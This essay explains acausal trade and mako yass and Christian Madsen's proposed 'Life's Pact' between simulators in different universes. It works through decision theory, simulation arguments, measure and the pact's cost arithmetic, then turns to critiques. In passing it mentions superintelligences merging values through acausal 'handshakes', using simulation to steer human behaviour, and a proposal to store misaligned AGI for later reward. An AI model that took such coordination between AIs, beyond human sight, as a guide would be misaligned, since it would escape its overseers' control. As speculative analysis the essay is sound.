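# mako yass on acausal trade between superintelligences

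## What is acausal trade, and what has mako yass written about it?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. The agents might live in separate universes, or so far apart that light will never travel between them. Neither can check that the other kept its side of the deal, or punish it for cheating. Whether rational agents would cooperate under those conditions is a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

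Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On the forum in 2016, mako yass and Christian Madsen proposed a pact between civilisations in different universes. mako yass later concluded that the pact's benefits do not justify what it requires, but still holds that superintelligences (minds far more capable than any human) could trade across universes. The material consists of speculative forum posts and comments, and mako yass has withdrawn part of it.

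### Choosing alongside a copy

The idea starts from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. They cannot talk, and they will never meet again. With some illustrative payoffs the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

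Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A treats B's choice as fixed. Defecting earns A 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects, so A defects. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, when they could each have had 3 by both cooperating.

Now suppose B is a near-copy of A, such as the same program running on another computer with the same inputs. The two will almost always make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term superrationality for the idea that you should choose as if everyone who reasons like you will choose the same. A superrational player cooperates here because 3 each is better than 1 each.

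B does not have to be a perfect copy of A. If B matches A's choice with probability p, then A can expect 3p from cooperating and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, from defecting. A does better by cooperating when p is above two thirds. At 90%, A can expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting.

Hofstadter also described a game for twenty players who do not know one another. Each may ask for a billion dollars, but a player who asks gets the money only if no one else asks. If they all reason alike and make a definite choice, no one gets anything, because either all of them ask or none do. Superrational players therefore choose a partly random policy. The best one all twenty can share, as LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* explains, is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one player then asks about 38% of the time, so each player's expected winnings are roughly $19 million.

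### Newcomb's problem

A defender of causal decision theory will reject the calculation with p because it seems to treat A's choice as affecting B's, when there is no causal link between them. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, isolates this disagreement.

A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed box. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The closed box contains the $1 million only if the predictor forecast that you would take just that box.

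By the time you choose, the closed box is already filled or empty, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so under causal decision theory you take both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. (By this calculation, any accuracy above 50.05% favours taking only the closed box.) Your choice is evidence about how the predictor filled the box, though it doesn't cause it, because the forecast and the choice both depend on how you think. In the game between copies, A's move is likewise evidence about B's move without causing it.

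Evidential decision theory accepts this directly and recommends whichever act would be the best news about the world. Updateless decision theory and its close relative, functional decision theory, reach the same conclusion by considering which decision procedure would do best overall, given that other things, such as a forecast or a copy's behaviour, depend on that procedure. LessWrong treats acausal trade as a special case of the updateless view. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and someone who takes both boxes has no reason to accept anything that relies on acausal trade.

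mako yass thinks this kind of reasoning is already common among people. In a comment on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, mako yass wrote that practising functional decision theory means being aware that "your decisions will be mirrored by others". In 2017 they applied the thought to elections. One vote almost never decides anything, but a whole class of like-minded people staying at home does, and on this view voters turn out because they sense the connection. Social pressure would explain turnout too, and mako yass preferred the superrational account mainly because it is simpler. Voters differ from one another much more than two copies of a program do, so it is not obvious how much one person's decision reveals about anyone else's.

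### From copies to strangers

The philosopher Gary Drescher developed Hofstadter's idea but still relied on the agents being identical or at least similar. In acausal trade, the partners may differ in design and want different things, and neither has to be certain that the other exists.

LessWrong illustrates this with two agents, T and S. T's goals need time above all, and S's goals need space. T is in a universe with plenty of space but little time, while S is in one with plenty of time but little space. Suppose T can use its resources to make either 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what S wants, and S has the same choice in reverse. Each gets 1 unit if both serve themselves, and 10 if they serve each other. But T would get 11 if S served T while T served itself, so this is the prisoner's dilemma again, with larger gains.

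T gives up 1 for a chance at 10, so the trade is worth making if being the sort of agent that serves S raises the chance that S serves T by more than 10 percentage points. That increase has to account for every doubt T has, including whether S exists. If T puts the odds that S exists at 5%, even perfect mirroring would raise the chance by only 5 points, which is too little to justify the trade.

T can never observe S, but it might somehow know S's source code, or know that the two share an architecture, so that its own thinking roughly simulates S's. It might also simulate S outright or work out S's behaviour by analysis. LessWrong adds a more general route, in which T knows only that S is a powerful optimiser with certain goals. The argument is that if defecting were the best policy for one of them, it would be best for the other too, and both would end up worse off, so the best policy must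 be to cooperate. This last inference is shakier than the rest because it works only if the two agents reason in parallel, which is what T wanted to find out.

Real goals would also need a messier mix of resources than time and space, and T may not be able to single out one partner. In the LessWrong post, mako yass suggests that T would then spread its favours across many possible partners, weighted by how likely each is to exist. He expects giving and receiving to balance well enough as intelligence increases, but doesn't derive this.

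Two objections come up early in most discussions of acausal trade. The first is that a clever agent would promise to cooperate and then back out at the last moment. But a partner who predicts well will have predicted that too, though this reply works only to the extent that the prediction is accurate. The second is that nobody can care about events in a place they will never see. But people care about strangers in distant countries and about suffering that ended centuries ago, so this kind of caring is at least possible.

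The reply about cheating explains why superintelligences are the usual parties in these stories. They would have the computing power to model one another in detail, and a mind made of software could be built to keep its commitments. They would also have reason to believe that the others exist, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal and many civilisations should end up producing it. A partner too weak to predict others is excluded because it can't make its cooperation depend on theirs, and a partner with too little to offer is also excluded.

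In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld argued that humans can already take part in acausal trade. His argument is that in a large enough universe, some inhabitants of other civilisations make decisions much as we do, so if we give weight to their values, they are more likely to give weight to ours. Nobody has to simulate anybody, because the cooperation depends on similar reasoning, as it did for the two copies.

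### Simulations, the multiverse and measure

mako yass and Madsen's pact relies on more than decision theory. It also needs simulated worlds, a great many universes and some way of weighing them against each other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that an advanced civilisation could run detailed simulations of its own history, with conscious people inside them. As the EA Forum's *Simulation argument* sets out, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches that stage, any civilisation that does reach it is extremely unlikely to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The case for the third option rests on how many simulations there could be. If only one civilisation in a hundred ran them, but each of those ran a thousand, simulated histories would outnumber original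 ones by ten to one.

In the pact, civilisations simulate universes with simpler physics than their own, whereas Bostrom's simulators copy their own past. Simulation is also one way for would-be traders to predict a partner. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, a forum dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, argues that a simulation of a world like ours would show who holds power after human-level AI arrives, what they value and whether they are willing to trade. Even a simulation made for entertainment would contain information that traders want.

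"Multiverse" can mean regions of our own universe beyond the reach of light, the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, or a collection of universes with different physical laws. In the broadest version, from the physicist Max Tegmark, every mathematically possible structure exists. The pact needs universes with different laws, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of distant galaxies.

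According to the EA Forum, if the universe is infinite, statements about what fraction of people are simulated may have no meaning. There are infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, and the ratio between them depends on the order in which one lists them. Writers on the subject therefore replace the count with a measure, the weight that a universe or an observer has in the multiverse. A universe with twice the measure of another counts twice as much in every expectation.

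It is much less clear what the weights represent. Some writers take measure to be a fact about reality. In *Shock Level 5*, Roko (2010) attributes to the LessWrong writer Wei Dai a different view, that all possible worlds are real and the probabilities express how much one cares about each. It matters a good deal which view is right, because on the second view, two traders who care about different worlds would have no fact to settle their disagreement.

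The usual candidate for the weights is the Solomonoff prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction. It halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The same halving occurs if you write a computer program by flipping coins. The chance of producing a particular program of k bits is 2 to the power −k, so a particular short program is far more likely to turn up than a particular long one. A universe whose laws take 10 more bits to write down than ours gets about a thousandth of our weight (1/1,024), and one whose laws take 100 more bits gets less than a trillionth of a trillionth.

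Solomonoff devised the prior to predict sequences of data, and using it to weight whole universes requires a further assumption. Program lengths also depend somewhat on the programming language. In a 2025 comment, mako yass insisted that the penalty applies to the laws that generate a world and not to its contents, since simple rules can produce complicated results. A universe full of stars, or of computers running simulations, gets no extra penalty for them if its laws are short. But richer physics may need longer laws, and a universe's weight falls exponentially as its laws get longer.

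### mako yass and the texts

mako yass is an information-system designer who, by makoyass's own description on the EA Forum, keeps most of their conceptual and AI writing on LessWrong. Compat is mako yass and Madsen's name for the study of pacts between civilisations in different universes, and Life's Pact is the particular pact that they expected most civilisations to adopt. The post that introduced both made little impression: LessWrong's *Simulation Hypothesis*, an index of writing on the subject, shows it with a score of 1 and 36 comments. mako yass told readers in the thread that they had hoped above all to reach someone who could break the idea.

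The texts, in order:

- 2 February 2016: *A Strange Argument about the potential Importance of Multiverse Theory* introduces compat and a pact to reward simulated beings who would do the same for others.
- 2017: in the comments under that post, mako yass sketches an argument that keeping the pact is not profitable.
- 2020: a further note in the same thread states that compat's accounts do not add up.
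- March 2024: mako yass (2024), in *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, proposes that developers store AI systems with the wrong goals, so that they can later reward any that cooperated.
- Probably December 2024: makoyass restates the storage proposal in a comment on the EA Forum.
- September 2025: mako yass defends trade between universes in the comments under Ebtekar (2025), *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?*
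- September to October 2025: mako yass argues in other LessWrong comments that the simulation hypothesis follows from what we already know of economics and technology.

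## How is the pact between simulators supposed to work?

Under Life's Pact, civilisations with spare computing power simulate other universes, usually with simpler physics than their own, and give a better existence to any inhabitants who would do the same for others. Nobody can propose the pact to anyone in another universe, so mako yass and Madsen expected each civilisation to work it out alone.

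### What a host does

A civilisation that has adopted the pact sets aside part of its computing power for a random search through possible laws of physics, looking for laws that can support life. When it finds some, it sets up a universe with random starting conditions and runs it until its heat death, the point at which no usable energy remains. (If life in that universe somehow manages without entropy, the host picks a cutoff.)

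The host watches without visibly interfering, so from the inside the simulation looks like a universe that nobody made. If intelligent life appears, the host checks whether it adopts the pact too. If it does, the host may improve the simulated world, perhaps by giving the inhabitants the power to reverse entropy, or it may move them to a separate reward simulation. Moving them should take less computation, because the original simulation has to follow its physical laws exactly, and mako yass guessed that most beings wouldn't need such accuracy in heaven. A reward simulation could therefore last far longer than the universe they came from.

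A commenter objected that this rewards nobody, because if a universe runs on fixed laws, a host who changes the simulation has only created a different, happier universe. mako yass replied that none of the influence is causal, and agreed with the commenter's restatement of the mechanism, in which the host finds beings who keep the pact, then runs a great many continuations of their lives that lead seamlessly into heaven. Most of the measure of those beings' futures then lies in the reward simulations. Whether this benefits the original beings depends on what a person is. mako yass and Madsen rely on patternism, the view that you are a pattern of information and survive wherever the pattern continues. Someone who thinks a copy of them would be a different person has no reason to want the reward.

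Simulating an advanced civilisation in full might take too many resources, so mako yass allowed that a host could move the inhabitants to a pleasant, approximate dream world before they grew past a certain size. The host would have to wait until they had shown whether they would keep the pact. mako yass therefore thought one could call the theory, compat, falsified if we woke up in such a world before we had built or committed to building any of these simulations ourselves.

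### Why adopt it?

The beings whom a host rewards never pay it back. Favours run from richer universes to simpler ones, and each civilisation helps those below in the hope of help from above. mako yass called it an "inverted pyramid scheme". The case for joining can be laid out like this:

1. **Uncertainty.** A civilisation can't tell whether it lives in a top-level universe or in a simulation run under the pact.
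2. **Richer hosts.** A universe with more intricate physics can support more powerful computers, so a host could give its simulated beings more than their own universe could ever contain.
3. **Correlated choice.** If a civilisation adopts the pact, that is evidence that others who reason the same way adopt it too, including any who might be simulating it.
4. **Convergence.** Those others are considering this pact and not some different one.
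5. **Conclusion.** Adopting the pact therefore raises the chance, by a civilisation's own estimate, that it has a host who will reward it. If the reward is large enough for the cost, it should adopt.

As a made-up example, suppose a civilisation must give up 1% of everything it could ever have to join the pact, and a reward simulation would be worth 100 times the full amount. Joining is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a reward by more than one in 10,000. mako yass and Madsen gave no figures, and this calculation later became the pact's main difficulty.

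mako yass described the reasoning as "hopefully not circular, but recursive". Hosts exist because civilisations in their position adopt the pact, and those civilisations adopt it because they may have hosts. Superrational agents can live with a loop like that, as two copies in a prisoner's dilemma do. But a multiverse in which everyone refuses is equally consistent, because nobody there has a host to hope for. Superrationality favours the cooperative outcome only if it really is better for the agents and they really are choosing alike.

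The premise about richer hosts could hold for several reasons. There may be no upper limit to how complex a life-supporting universe can be, civilisations may not become much rarer as complexity rises, or nobody may be able to work out where the limit lies. If the premise fails, mako yass suggested that civilisations with physics about as rich as ours could still simulate us closely enough by approximation. Given how many alternatives mako yass offered, he or she seems not to have been confident in any one of them.

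*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, a LessWrong post from November 2015, presents a simpler version of the argument. It proposes that people build simulations of worlds like ours, each with a very long afterlife attached, because doing so would be evidence that we live in one. The title refers to Calvin because some Calvinists try to live as the saved would, even though they believe God has already decided whom to save. In the post's illustration, a reader's credence in being simulated is 4% when a movement to build such simulations begins, 20% when the simulations exist but haven't been switched on, 50% when they are running, and 95% if nearly all of them produce simulations of their own.

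Even someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem could make those updates, since a civilisation that builds simulations shows that civilisations do build them. That person would have grounds to hope for an afterlife, but no selfish reason to help build one. Life's Pact needs the correlated-choice premise to supply that reason.

### The "primal" claim

The pact depends heavily on civilisations converging on it. mako yass called it "primal", meaning that most civilisations would find it independently and recognise it as the natural one to settle on, much as they would all discover mathematics.

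Without this claim, the argument has the same weakness as Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. A standard reply is that one can also imagine a god who rewards unbelief, and the wager gives no reason to bet on one god rather than the other. One can likewise imagine a host who rewards civilisations for refusing to run simulations, or for following some arbitrary rule. The size of the reward can guide a civilisation's choice only if some hosts are much more likely than others. If the pact is primal, the hosts who follow it greatly outnumber the eccentric ones, and a civilisation knows which rule to follow.

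mako yass offered no proof, and admitted to not knowing enough mathematics to prove the claim or to disprove it, adding that a disproof would be more useful. They and Madsen had originally used one name for both the theory and the pact, on the assumption that the theory could lead to only one. By 2016 they accepted that rival groups of simulators might coexist under incompatible pacts.

One commenter saw no reason why most species would ever adopt the pact, and called the explanation mostly wishful thinking. mako yass answered that the decision theory behind it is "the wishful thinking that makes itself correct". That fairly describes how two copies come to cooperate, but the copies already know which game they are playing. The commenter doubted that different species would arrive at this pact at all.

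There is a little evidence of independent discovery. mako yass listed "Hypothetical Independent Co-inventors" among the project's team and invited them to come forward. One reader did, but said they had been religious for too long to trust themselves with an idea that had no direct evidence. *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* had appeared less than three months before, and a commenter there noted that the physicist Frank Tipler had proposed simulated afterlives decades earlier. But all of these people are human, and most of them were reading the same forum. The 2015 version also lacks the pact's central condition, because it gives an afterlife to everyone in the simulation, whether or not they would run simulations themselves. If two members of one forum can differ on that, it is hard to be confident that aliens would agree.

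### Rewards, hidden hosts and the missing button

mako yass argued that hosts should reward those who keep the pact rather than punish those who don't, because the pact exists only because civilisations choose it, and they won't choose one that leaves them worse off than having no pact. That limits how much punishment it can include. mako yass contrasted the pact with Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and failed to help create it.

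This answer works when the members of a pact are also its possible victims. It is less convincing if some hosts are sure that nobody is simulating them and could gain by threatening others. *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* suggests that higher worlds might punish lower ones for not creating heavens. mako yass couldn't see how punishments would help those who keep the pact, but was "not sure about this yet".

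Beings who ignore the pact face a mild penalty by default. On the patternist view, their experience might continue after death, but only in minor simulations that happened to recreate them, and whoever ran those might not be friendly. Avoiding such "surreal hells" was one of the original motives for compat.

Hosts have to stay hidden because the pact depends on civilisations being unsure whether they are simulated. A civilisation that knew it was in a top-level universe would have little reason to join, since no host could reward it. Suppose hosts worked visible miracles in 90% of their simulations. A civilisation that initially put its chance of being simulated at 50%, then searched its records and found no miracles, would have to lower that estimate to about 9%. It would then devote fewer resources to simulating others, and the beings it simulated would be worse off. If hosts never intervene,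 a civilisation that finds no miracles has no reason to change its estimate.

mako yass did leave room for an exception. A host could perform miracles as long as no good evidence of them survived, which in practice means showing them to unreliable witnesses and keeping away from sceptics, archivists and superintelligences. This would be expensive, because the host would have to fool every statistical test that a future AI in the simulation might run on the historical record.

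A commenter on *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* argued that if simulated heavens were common, we should expect to be in one already, and we don't seem to be. The objection applies at least as strongly to Life's Pact, whose reward simulations are supposed to be numerous and long. Its force depends on whether we should treat ourselves as randomly drawn from all observers, including those in heaven, or only from those who don't yet know their situation.

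A commenter asked why hosts who want to reward cooperation would simulate whole universes, when they could simulate people in a room and ask them to press a button, and why we don't find ourselves in a world where keeping the pact is that easy. mako yass replied that the pact has to influence universes that are not simulations, which are nearer the top of the hierarchy of complexity and so can provide the richest and longest reward simulations. Someone who finds a button marked "heaven" knows that a host put it there, and whether they press it reveals little about what an unsimulated civilisation would do with its computers, so the test has to look like the situation of a civilisation that may be alone.

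The same commenter asked why a host should simulate universes simpler than its own when their inhabitants could never simulate it. mako yass said that favouring more complex universes seemed "a decent idea", and left the question for a superintelligence to settle.

### What people can do, and the hope for religion

The pact requires almost nothing of anyone alive today, because nobody can yet simulate a universe. mako yass also expected that if a valid pact exists, the AI we eventually build will infer it without help. Researchers don't need to have heard of it, and agnostics can "carry on with business as usual". mako yass said people who worked on the theory might be rewarded, but admitted not knowing why.

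The post gives compat a cultural role. It has a heaven, a code of conduct and a creator whom no one can see, and mako yass thought believers might recognise their own traditions in it. Having many hosts suits polytheists, and since the hosts all play the same part, the idea might suit monotheists too. The divide between theists and agnostics might also narrow. mako yass feared that without such a reconciliation, a future AI acting for humanity would have to settle for an "ugly compromise" between groups with incompatible values.

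This seems optimistic. The pact tests whether a civilisation runs simulations, while religions are concerned with worship, conduct and particular events in history. Two believers who disagree about those things could both accept the pact and go on disagreeing. mako yass also warned the formerly religious reader that a theory which becomes more probable when people think about it is dangerous for rationalists with a spiritual past. But mako yass remained interested in theology, and in a 2025 comment called the simulation hypothesis "the most lucid theology to have ever been done", arguing that we are now close enough to being an advanced species to describe one in more detail.

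### Alexander's version

On April Fools' Day 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander published "The Hour I First Believed", which also derives the existence of a god from trade and simulation. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen 2022) sets out the argument step by step before rejecting it.

Alexander starts with a multiverse of mathematical universes, many of which end up under the control of a superintelligence. These superintelligences trade acausally by simulating one another. Striking a separate bargain with every partner would be inefficient, so they make what Alexander calls a values handshake, in which each replaces its goals with a compromise between everyone's. If one AI wants paperclips and a somewhat weaker one wants thumbtacks, both might adopt a goal of 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks.

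Alexander uses a problem called counterfactual mugging to explain why strong superintelligences would give weak ones more than the weak could get by bargaining. God tosses a coin. On heads he asks you for $5, and on tails he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gets you nothing, but an AI built to pay would average almost $500,000 over the two outcomes. By the same logic, a powerful superintelligence should be generous to weak ones because it might have been weak itself. Alexander concludes that all of them would merge into one entity that maximises everybody's total utility, which he identifies with the moral law.

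The pact involves ordinary mortals through simulation capture. The entity simulates a thousand copies of a person and, at the moment the original dies, lets the copies live on in a world it chooses. People who expected this would have a reason to do what the entity wanted.

| | Life's Pact | Alexander's entity |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to join | You may be in a simulation run by a civilisation that reasons as you do | Superintelligences gain by trading with one another |
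| What members do | Simulate universes and reward those who keep the pact | Replace their own values with a shared compromise |
| What earns an afterlife | Adopting the pact | Being a good person |
| What resembles a god | Each host, to the beings it simulates | One set of values across all universes |

Both schemes use simulation to reward beings whom no one can reach causally, but they depend on different kinds of knowledge. If every superintelligence knew that it was in a top-level universe, Alexander's trade would still make sense, but Life's Pact would lose most of its appeal. Alexander's traders also have to know a lot about one another, while a civilisation considering Life's Pact needs only good reason to think that its possible hosts reason as it does.

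Issawiki's commentary on the essay *The Hour I First Believed* accepts that something like a universal law among superintelligences is plausible but expects it to look alien to us. If most civilisations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, the law will be a compromise that averages in those mistakes, and following it may have little to do with being good. Life's Pact is less exposed to this problem because its members don't have to merge their values.

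Issawiki also points out that simulation capture is less convenient than it sounds. To continue a person's life from the moment of death, the entity needs to know the exact state of that person's mind, which requires having already simulated the whole life. Under Life's Pact, the host has that information because it has been simulating the entire universe from the start, which takes correspondingly more computation.

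## Does the pact pay for itself?

A civilisation that keeps the pact spends resources on simulating other universes and on rewarding some of their inhabitants. It gets something back only if it has a host of its own. In the comments under the 2016 post, mako yass and a commenter tried to work out when the return would exceed the cost. After several rounds of mismatched definitions, mako yass settled on an inequality:

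Rah > Rasp × (Rap + Rah)

Each term is a fraction of the host's total resources. Rap is the share the host spends on simulating physical universes, and Rah is the share it spends on reward simulations. Rasp is the share a simulated civilisation can use inside its own universe. mako yass expected Rasp to be much smaller than Rap, because computing a universe takes far more resources than its inhabitants can ever use.

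The left side is what the simulated civilisation receives, and the right side is what it gives up, assuming it follows the same policy as its host and so gives away the same fraction of its own, much smaller resources. mako yass treated utility as roughly equal to computing capacity, reasoning that a civilisation that knows what it likes will just want more of it.

Suppose a host spends 10% of its resources on physical simulations and 5% on rewards, and its simulated civilisation can use 0.1% of the host's resources. The civilisation gives up 15% of its share, or 0.015% of the host's resources, and gets back 5%, more than 300 times as much. The host could cut its reward budget to 0.1% and the civilisation would still get back about ten times what it gave.

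But this assumes that the civilisation already has a host. Some civilisation at the top has none, and in this example the host has spent 0.15 and might get nothing back. Together, the two civilisations have put in 0.15015 and got out 0.05, because the rest went on running the simulations. A civilisation that can't tell which of the two it is has to count what both put in. The pact can then return more than it uses only if hosts have far more resources than the universes below them.

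### Why richer hosts count for less

In 2017 mako yass told Oesterheld, who had joined the thread, that there was an outline of a disproof. Its premises are that the Solomonoff prior is the best guide to how much measure a universe has, and that a universe with the resources to simulate ours in enough detail must have far more complex physics. It follows that such hosts have orders of magnitude less measure than universes like ours that nobody simulates. The chance of having a host is then too low for even the largest reward to make the pact worthwhile.

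The same commenter had raised this worry in earlier comments, arguing that a host's reward simulations must outweigh the ordinary lives it simulates as well as all the matching lives in universes without a host. mako yass agreed that richer universes might be unable to run enough simulations to raise the chance of being in one to a half, but wasn't yet convinced that they couldn't.

mako yass admitted to not having "actually multiplied any numbers". Here is one way to do so, with invented figures and the assumption that twice the resources are worth twice as much. Take a simpler universe with resources U that spends a share c of them on the pact, and a possible host with resources R that spends a share h on rewards for universes of that kind. If the host's laws are k bits longer, it has 2^−k times the measure. The simpler universe pays cU, and the reward it can expect is hR × 2^−k. (The small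 amount that simulated civilisations spend hardly changes the result.) The pact therefore pays only if:

R/U > (c/h) × 2^k

With c at 0.15, h at 0.05 and k at 20, the host needs about 3.1 million times the resources of the simpler universe. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. If the host's laws are 100 bits longer than the simpler universe's, the host needs nearly 4 million trillion trillion times the resources.

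A host with low measure can still make simulated civilisations outnumber the others by running a huge number of simulations. This doesn't change the expected reward, because the simulated civilisations all share one reward budget. Running 1,000 simulations instead of one makes a given civilisation roughly 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation, but cuts each reward to a thousandth. The 999 extra simulations also use more of the host's resources. Only a civilisation that is nearly as happy with a small reward as with a large one would gain from the change.

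In 2020 mako yass added a note to the thread saying that compat's accounting doesn't add up, because "we can't get more measure than we spend by trading up". The calculation supports this unless resources grow quickly enough with complexity. The conclusion is well supported if both premises hold, though neither is certain.

### Could capacity grow fast enough?

mako yass left an escape route. Nobody knows how the complexity of a universe's laws relates to the computing power available inside it. If capacity grew as fast as measure fell, mako yass thought, compat "may have some legs to stand on".

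In the example, whether the pact is worthwhile depends on how much each extra bit of law multiplies the host's capacity. If each bit multiplies it by 1.5, then 20 extra bits give the host about 3,300 times the capacity, far short of the 3.1 million times it needs. If each bit triples it, the host has about 3.5 billion times the capacity, and the pact is easily worthwhile. The break-even rate is a little over a doubling per bit, because the host has to make up for the capacity the simulations use as well as for its lower measure.

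Longer laws may not be needed. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a few bits are enough to specify a lawful universe, and gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. People have built working computers out of those cells, and the grid can be as large as you like. mako yass guessed that a computer built by creatures in such a world would be larger and require more resources than ours, but didn't know whether anyone could prove it. If some universes have laws as short as ours and far more usable computing power, the second premise of the disproof is false.

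Another commenter's remark counts against this escape. If some universes had no real limits on computation, they could hold vastly more of everything, so most observers, by measure, should be in them. But computation is limited in our universe. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to any multiverse in which capacity grows faster than measure falls. A defender of the pact could answer that we may be living in a simulation run from one of those richer universes, and that its host chose our limits. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that such hosts exist, which is the point in dispute.

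Wei Dai has argued that hosts don't need different laws. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes the argument in a discussion of whether simulators could manipulate someone who relies on the Solomonoff prior. Wei Dai imagines two universes with the same laws and different starting conditions. In one, a civilisation spreads everywhere and runs a trillion simulations of a planet in the other. The shortest description of any one simulation consists of the shared laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. This description needn't be much longer than that of the original planet, because the civilisation and its computers develop from the starting conditions without further description. The simulations could then greatly outweigh the original if civilisations often run them.

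This is a good reply to the claim that we are very unlikely to be in a simulation, but it doesn't make the pact profitable. If k is zero, the host still needs three times the resources of the universe it rewards, and two universes with the same laws should have similar resources on average. Civilisations that all spend 15% of their resources to hand out 5% lose resources overall, however many of them are in simulations. The post also lists obstacles for Wei Dai's simulators, who would need simple laws, a quick path to intelligent life, plenty of computing power and a strong interest in influencing other universes. Speed matters because pointing to something very late in a universe's history can take many bits.

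mako yass had excluded hosts with physics like ours from the disproof, calling their simulations ancestor simulations. Feeling that it would be undesirable to live in one, mako yass suggested that we commit never to run any, so as to make it less likely that we are in one. Oesterheld credits the same suggestion to Paul Almond in 2010, along with its opposite, which is to run many kind simulations in the hope of an afterlife. Oesterheld adds a caution that applies to both. If civilisations that run simulations can produce vastly more worlds than exist without them, nearly everyone is in a simulation whatever we decide, and our decision barely changes the odds.

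### The quantum immortality fallback

For a time mako yass had another defence, which didn't require a high chance of being in a simulation. It relied on quantum immortality, the idea that if every quantum outcome happens in some branch of reality, there is always a branch where you survive, and you only ever experience those branches. mako yass thought that surviving this way for long enough would be horrible. On this version of compat, a reward simulation only has to be a more likely continuation of your life than the horrible ones.

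Suppose 1,000 computers are running your mind, then 999 stop and the last one continues your life in heaven. You can be sure of heaven if all that matters is what you experience next, but you have lost 99.9% of yourself if it matters how much of you there is. The measure objection is much weaker if only your next experience matters, because a host's low measure cancels out when you compare it only with continuations that are just as rare.

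The commenter doubted that the alternative was so frightening, because copies of a person that survive by extraordinary luck should have little measure, and minds formed by random fluctuations would probably have vague, absurd experiences rather than agonising ones. mako yass still thought that someone whose mind had stopped on all but one of 1,000 computers would care a great deal about the last one.

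By 2017 mako yass had given this up, having concluded that continuing as a pattern means little to living things if it comes with a drastic loss of measure. Madsen was mostly unmoved by the disproof, though mako yass wasn't sure whether he had given it much attention. Madsen had always preferred the parts of compat that rely on patternism, so his disagreement may come down to which of the two views of survival is right, which the resource calculation can't settle.

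### Abstention, nesting and wishful thinking

The pact also needs civilisations to stay uncertain about their position. The commenter pointed out that if civilisations ever worked out the correct measure, they could place themselves in the ranking of universes. The civilisation at the top would know that nobody could reward it and would abstain. The next one down would foresee this and abstain too, and so on to the bottom.

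Oesterheld describes the same problem with a game called the donation ladder. Players stand in a long line, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. If they reason alike and don't know their positions, they should all give, because a player who gives has probably received $5 from the player before. If they know their positions, the first player has no reason to give, so the second expects nothing and keeps the $2, and so on down the line. Oesterheld says simulators and the beings they simulate form this kind of hierarchy.

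mako yass and Oesterheld have the same remedy, which is to commit to giving before you find out where you are. An updateless agent can do this, and mako yass added that hosts could enforce it by rewarding only civilisations that committed in time. This answers the objection as far as it goes, but a commitment is worth making only if it pays on average over all the positions you might be in. Every player on the ladder counts equally. If each player had a thousandth of the weight of the next, as universes would if their laws differed by 10 bits, giving up $2 would bring an expected return of about half a cent. Committing early doesn't help with that.

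mako yass had found a similar chain of refusals starting from the bottom. Nobody gains by simulating civilisations too simple to simulate others, so the pact leaves them out. The civilisations just above them then have nobody worth simulating, so the pact leaves those out too. mako yass's answer was to add a rule that hosts must simulate the simplest ones anyway, on the grounds that every part of the pact is arbitrary to some extent. That is a costly thing to admit about a pact that strangers are supposed to discover independently, since each added rule is one more thing they all have to guess.

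A different commenter objected that nested simulations would use too much of the host's computing power. If the beings we simulate run simulations of their own, our computers have to run those too, along with any simulations nested inside them. mako yass replied that a civilisation that didn't run simulations would do something else with its resources, which might be even harder for the host to compute. mako yass added that simulated computers might be regular enough for the host to run on specialised hardware. The commenter answered that computers are about the hardest thing to simulate, because the host can't skip the steps of a calculation the way it can treat a distant galaxy as a single point.

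mako yass later realised that the two of them had different kinds of simulation in mind. If each level has simpler physics than the one above, the chain ends at a level where computers are impractical. If each level approximates the same physics, the commenter's objection is much stronger. mako yass conceded that hosts might then fake the lower levels, leaving simulated civilisations with false memories of having run simulations. That would save money, but nobody would be living in the faked levels to receive a reward. Nesting doesn't refute the pact by itself, though it does raise the cost of simulations relative to rewards, which the pact can't easily afford.

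Including measure makes the complaint that the whole thing is wishful thinking more precise. Correlated choice can make a wish about other agents' decisions come true. If we keep the pact, perhaps richer civilisations keep it too. But the disproof depends on how much measure those civilisations have, and our choice has no bearing on that.

### Is trade through simulation possible at all?

Heinen goes further and argues that trade through simulation can't happen. Heinen is criticizing Alexander's essay, in which superintelligences in separate universes negotiate by simulating one another.

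The first argument is that a host can't communicate with its own perfect simulation, and so can't learn from it what the other side will do, because the simulation is identical in its qualities to a real universe and real universes can't communicate. This doesn't work, because two universes can match in every internal detail while one of them runs on a computer that its host can inspect. Causally separate universes can't communicate, but a host and its simulation aren't causally separate.

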